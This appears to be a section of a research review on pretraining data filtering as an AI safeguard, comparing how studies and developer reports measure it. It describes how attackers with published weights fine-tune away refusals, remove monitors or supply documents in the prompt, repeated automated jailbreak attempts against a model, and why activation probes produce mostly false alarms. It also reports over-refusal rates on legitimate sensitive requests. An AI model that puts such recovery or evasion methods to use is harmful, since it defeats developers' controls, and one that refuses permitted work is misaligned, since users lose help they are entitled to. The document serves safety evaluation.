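Harmless fine-tuning is closer to a test that the studies share, but its results don't cleanly separate filters that removed knowledge from those that removed a tendency. The filtered biology models' scores did not change after training on Wikipedia. The model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest text complied with many harmful requests after further training on mathematics. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on filtered data produced more unsafe images after further training on only safe ones. But Tice and colleagues' models, which also differed in a tendency, stayed about the same. Even with this test, the studies used different training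 data and measured different outputs.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) used post-hoc unlearning, not filtering, to study both dangerous knowledge and a tendency, toxicity, in the same four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for one designed for toxicity. The toxicity objective used probes to find a toxicity direction at each of nine layers, then trained the model so that its activations on toxic text no longer pointed in that direction.

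This suggests, but only weakly, that toxicity and knowledge call for different methods. Atil and colleagues also report a score that combines forgetting with general ability. RMU, the standard method for unlearning knowledge, raised the knowledge score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B and slightly lowered the toxicity score. On the other three models, it changed the knowledge score by at most 0.01. Since RMU barely affected knowledge in most of the models, its failure on toxicity doesn't show much about whether the two need different methods.

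A controlled experiment could add four kinds of invented content to one corpus: facts in coined words, facts in ordinary words, insults in coined words, and condescension in ordinary words. Researchers would train an unfiltered baseline and four filtered models, each missing one kind, and replace the removed text with the same amount of neutral text. They would repeat every run with several random seeds and give all the models the same chat training. To test the claim about few documents, they would also compare concentrating the target content in a few documents with spreading the same amount over many.

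They would then apply all five measures from the table to every model, steer at equal loss, and score willingness separately from accuracy. To put the measures on a common scale, they would divide each difference from the baseline by the variation between seeds. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, facts will be harder to restore than insults or condescension, whatever the vocabulary. If Rathi and Radford's account is right, coined words will make refusals easier to teach for both facts and tendencies. If the results varied between measures but not between kinds of content, the apparent conflict would have come mainly from the measures.

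Researchers could run a cheaper version of this experiment with existing models. O'Brien and colleagues released their biology models, so others could steer them and train them to refuse. Researchers could also fine-tune Li and colleagues' clean model on abusive text until it was as toxic as the unsteered model trained with 10% 4chan text. Abuse requires few precise facts, so if O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, this should take far less text than restoring the filtered knowledge of biology.

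## Which measure should a safety decision rest on?

It makes more sense to match measures to decisions than to look for the best measure overall. A company that publishes a model's weights needs to know what other people could make the model do by modifying it, while a company that runs a chatbot needs to know what the chatbot will write for its users. A measure that directly captures one of these may be only indirect evidence of the other.

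### Publishing the weights

For this decision, the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the capability comes closest to measuring the outcome, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove a monitor, leave out a steering vector or train away refusals. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of papers in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid safeguards added after pretraining. Probe accuracy, steering results and refusal rates apply only to the model as released.

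The effort needed to recover a capability only indirectly measures actual harm. An attacker who restores the baseline's score on a biology exam may still be unable to do anything dangerous with the model. The measured effort also depends on the test and, as Rosati and colleagues showed, on which of several equivalent forms the weights take. A cautious developer would therefore act on the lowest estimate that a serious recovery attempt produces.

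The attacker's other options matter too. The AI company Reflection published the weights of a model called Beam in November 2026 and judged the release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of comparable open models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates this as limited for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. The reasoning can be put as a formula. If restoring the capability in a filtered model costs R, and getting it from the best alternative costs M, an attacker has to pay only

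min(R, M).

Raising R above M therefore achieves nothing on its own. But if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes an alternative that developers can use to justify the next one, and M can only fall.

### Running a hosted chatbot

Users of a hosted chatbot can't change its weights, so the outcome to measure is what the model writes, including how often it refuses harmless requests. Steering results count as outcomes only if the developer will steer the deployed model.

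Beam's refusal rate varied widely between types of request, so a single overall rate would be misleading. Reflection tested Beam on human-written conversations covering 15 kinds of harm. It refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. It refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, but complied with only 70.8% of requests that were sensitive but legitimate. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it refused just 2.3%. A developer who tested only ordinary traffic would have missed most of the over-refusal, which is concentrated around sensitive subjects, where a filtered model is also likely to make mistakes.

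The reinforcement learning stage of Beam's training raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged Beam's safety training with its other skills, partly reversed both changes. Whether each stage looks like an improvement therefore depends on which of the two rates is used.

An attacker's persistence also matters. The security company Gray Swan attacked Beam with an automated system that attempted each harmful goal up to 200 times. Few attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. So a developer also needs to know how useful the model's answer is when it fails to refuse. Filtering can make that answer less useful, because a jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned.

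The amount of training needed to recover a filtered capability is indirect evidence about a hosted model's safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers for the argument that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the harmful capability altogether. That could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. But it doesn't show how the chatbot will behave with its users. The amount of training needed becomes directly relevant if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model or someone steals the weights.

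### Monitoring activations

If a developer wants to run a probe on a hosted model and send suspicious conversations to human reviewers, probe accuracy is close to the outcome the developer cares about, but only when it is measured on the distinction the monitor has to draw. A probe that separates medicine from everything else is little help in finding the few dangerous questions about viruses. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering made probes worse at finer distinctions.

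Accuracy can also mislead when dangerous messages are rare. Take a million messages, of which 100 are dangerous, and a probe that is right about 99% of each kind. It catches 99 dangerous messages but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

of its alarms are real. Researchers usually test probes on sets where target and other texts are about equally common, which hides this problem. A more useful figure is the share of dangerous messages that the probe catches at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle.

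Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could make monitoring easier, because an advanced model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason at length about a task in that subject. If the model writes this reasoning down, a classifier would have more text to judge, which might make up for a weaker probe.

### Giving trusted users the capability back

A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to use the knowledge that a filter removed. Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a fully capable one. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. From this they infer that a developer could make the capable model fairly efficiently by training the filtered one on the missing content, but that doing so would still be expensive for an adversary.

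For this purpose, it helps if the capability takes little effort to restore. This is also harmless if the model stays on the developer's servers, because outsiders can't fine-tune it. If the weights are public, however, the developer and the attacker start from the same model, so the developer can restore the capability more easily only with better data or more skill. The developer has the documents that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld those documents as a precaution. A developer could measure this advantage by restoring the capability twice, once with the removed documents and once with text that an outsider could realistically collect.

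They also suggest a method that needs no further training. A company could keep dual-use documents in a database and let the model read them only when it is working for a trusted user. It could withdraw one person's access without changing the model for anyone else. The company would then need to measure how well a filtered model uses documents in its prompt, which none of the four measures covers.

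### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions that experts could answer unaided and other people would find hard, but that anyone could answer easily after reading the abstract. Each model took the 1,000-question test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the relevant passage supplied.

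The filtered models and the unfiltered baseline both did well on the open-book version. Models with circuit breaking often answered incorrectly even when the passage they were given contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to filtering therefore covered a weakness of filtering alone. But no model resisted the attack when the team both fine-tuned it on the biology papers and supplied the passage. The paper gives the scores only as a graph.

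For a hosted model, this is a good reason to use both methods, because users can't fine-tune away the circuit breaking. Circuit breaking would interfere with the database for trusted users, though, so that service would need a version of the model without it. For published weights, the combined attack keeps the capability within reach even when recovering it takes a great deal of fine-tuning.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can search for the information, a person could read it without the model's help. Their questions also test whether the model can find an answer in a short passage, which is the least worrying use of supplied text. The argument is weaker for a model that can combine information from many documents and carry out a long task that its user couldn't do alone. A harder test would give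 several medical papers to a model trained without medical text and ask about cases that none of the papers describes. If the filtered model still matched the baseline, the filter would offer little protection against anyone who could supply the relevant papers.

The gap may also widen as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered skill from a few examples in the prompt, including examples that a search tool retrieves. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected slightly fewer harmful requests with search switched on. These tests measured Beam's willingness to help, but not how much the search results improved its answers.

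### Is data or compute the attacker's main cost?

The fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. They expect good data to be the main constraint, since the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. They infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and significant help from experts.

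The $200,000 figure probably overstates the cost of an attack like theirs, because it also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, as well as exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need. Whatever the true cost, only the first attacker has to pay it. Someone who restores the capability can publish the new weights for everyone else to use for free.

The argument also depends on how data quality affects the speed of recovery, and O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, which used specialist papers and Wikipedia articles, cover only two levels of quality. Researchers could safely test more by filtering medicine out of a model's pretraining data and then attacking that same model with clinical papers, general biology textbooks and unsorted health pages. If unsorted pages worked nearly as well as clinical papers, the need for good data would do little to stop an attacker.

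### How much weight should recovery cost carry?

The case for making recovery cost the main measure is that it covers people the developer can't supervise. Refusal training may work on millions of users and still fail against one person who has the weights and fine-tunes the model for a few hundred steps. If that person could cause a catastrophe, the model's behavior with the average user is a poor guide to the risk.

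Most users, however, never fine-tune a model. A filter affects them through refusals of harmless questions, wrong answers and what the model writes about unfamiliar subjects. A filter can make a capability harder to recover through fine-tuning and also make all of this worse, as document filtering did in Rathi and Radford's refusal test. A developer who measured only how hard the capability was to recover would count that model as an improvement on the baseline.

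Which measure should matter most depends on how the harm arises. With knowledge that could help someone cause mass casualties, a single attacker may account for most of the risk, so it seems right to publish the weights only if recovering the knowledge would take some minimum amount of effort. Good refusal rates shouldn't make up for failing this requirement, and meeting it shouldn't be enough for approval, given the open-book result. With abusive language, the harm is spread over many ordinary conversations, and an attacker probably needs few facts to bring the behaviour back, so detoxification results and over-refusal should count for more, even if the weights are public.

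### What developers publish

Developers' reports only partly match these needs. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and gave each pair the same number of examples. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the lead over guessing fell by

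(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

The team found no significant drop on the harmless tests, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose.

Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an error of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The test format affects the result even more. Calculated the same way, the reduction from O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter is 42% on their multiple-choice questions, but on the cloze test the filter removed the baseline's whole lead.

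The Anthropic study measures capability but none of the four kinds of control. It lists recovery through fine-tuning or prompting as future work. The study also shows that a filter's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the model. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best among the classifiers that the team compared on artificial documents. But when the team used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful capability.

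Reflection reports Beam's refusals and over-refusals thoroughly, but its safety chapter has no results for probes, steering or adversarial fine-tuning, and no comparison with an unfiltered model. Reflection monitored Beam by having another model read Beam's output. The pretraining filter targeted pornography and personal data, and Reflection leaves filters for individual harms to later models. Elsewhere the report mentions excluding malware and other hacking material, but it gives no measurement of the effect.

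Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models compared. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Because this knowledge is already in the weights, Beam's main safeguard in biology is its training to refuse. On a separate benchmark, it refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests and answered 97.2% of 144 harmless ones. The most important missing figure is how much fine-tuning removes those refusals. Reflection recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning, so it is worth testing whether even customers' harmless fine-tuning has this effect.

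Reflection ran one experiment that comes closer to real harm than any of the four measures. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. But the Beam group used a pre-launch version, and the trial did not test what an adversarially fine-tuned version could do.

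In October 2026, Moonshot published a comparison of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still beat its predecessor. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the filtered material from both mid-training, a late phase of base training, and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining filtering. Neither article includes a measure of how much effort it would take to restore the capability, which is the most important figure for a model with public weights.

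| | Anthropic study | Beam report | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on harmful capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with an unfiltered model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe accuracy | No | No | No |
| Steering | No | No | No |
| Refusals with over-refusal | No | Yes | No |
| Recovery cost | No | No | No |

### A short reporting standard

A developer who cites filtering as a safeguard could reasonably publish the following:

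- Results for developer control and resistance to restoration on the same model. For a chatbot, that means refusals and over-refusals, including harmless questions just outside the filtered subject. If the developer relies on a probe, it also means the exact distinction tested and the rate of false alarms.
- A comparison with an unfiltered baseline at equal cost to general ability. Li and colleagues' steering advantage on one toxicity test almost disappeared once the comparison held the loss equal.
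- Results from several training runs with different random seeds, and a statement of whether the error bars reflect those runs or only the number of test questions.
- The threshold for recovery, chosen before the attack. It should include an absolute score as well as the baseline's level, since a weak baseline makes full recovery look alarming and a strong one can make partial recovery look safe.
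- The attack data, number of tokens, optimiser, learning rates tried and weights that the attacker could change, with results for more than one equivalent form of the model. Where publishing the data would itself be dangerous, a description of its source and quality would do.
- Scores with relevant documents in the prompt, before and after fine-tuning.

Large developers can't do all of this at full scale. Pretraining Beam took 6,144 processors about three weeks, or about 3 million processor-hours. Training an unfiltered version as well would double that, even without repeated runs. Pairs of smaller models, like those in the Anthropic study, could supply the baseline and the repeated seeds. The refusal, fine-tuning and open-book tests need only the finished model and use a small fraction of the compute it took to train.
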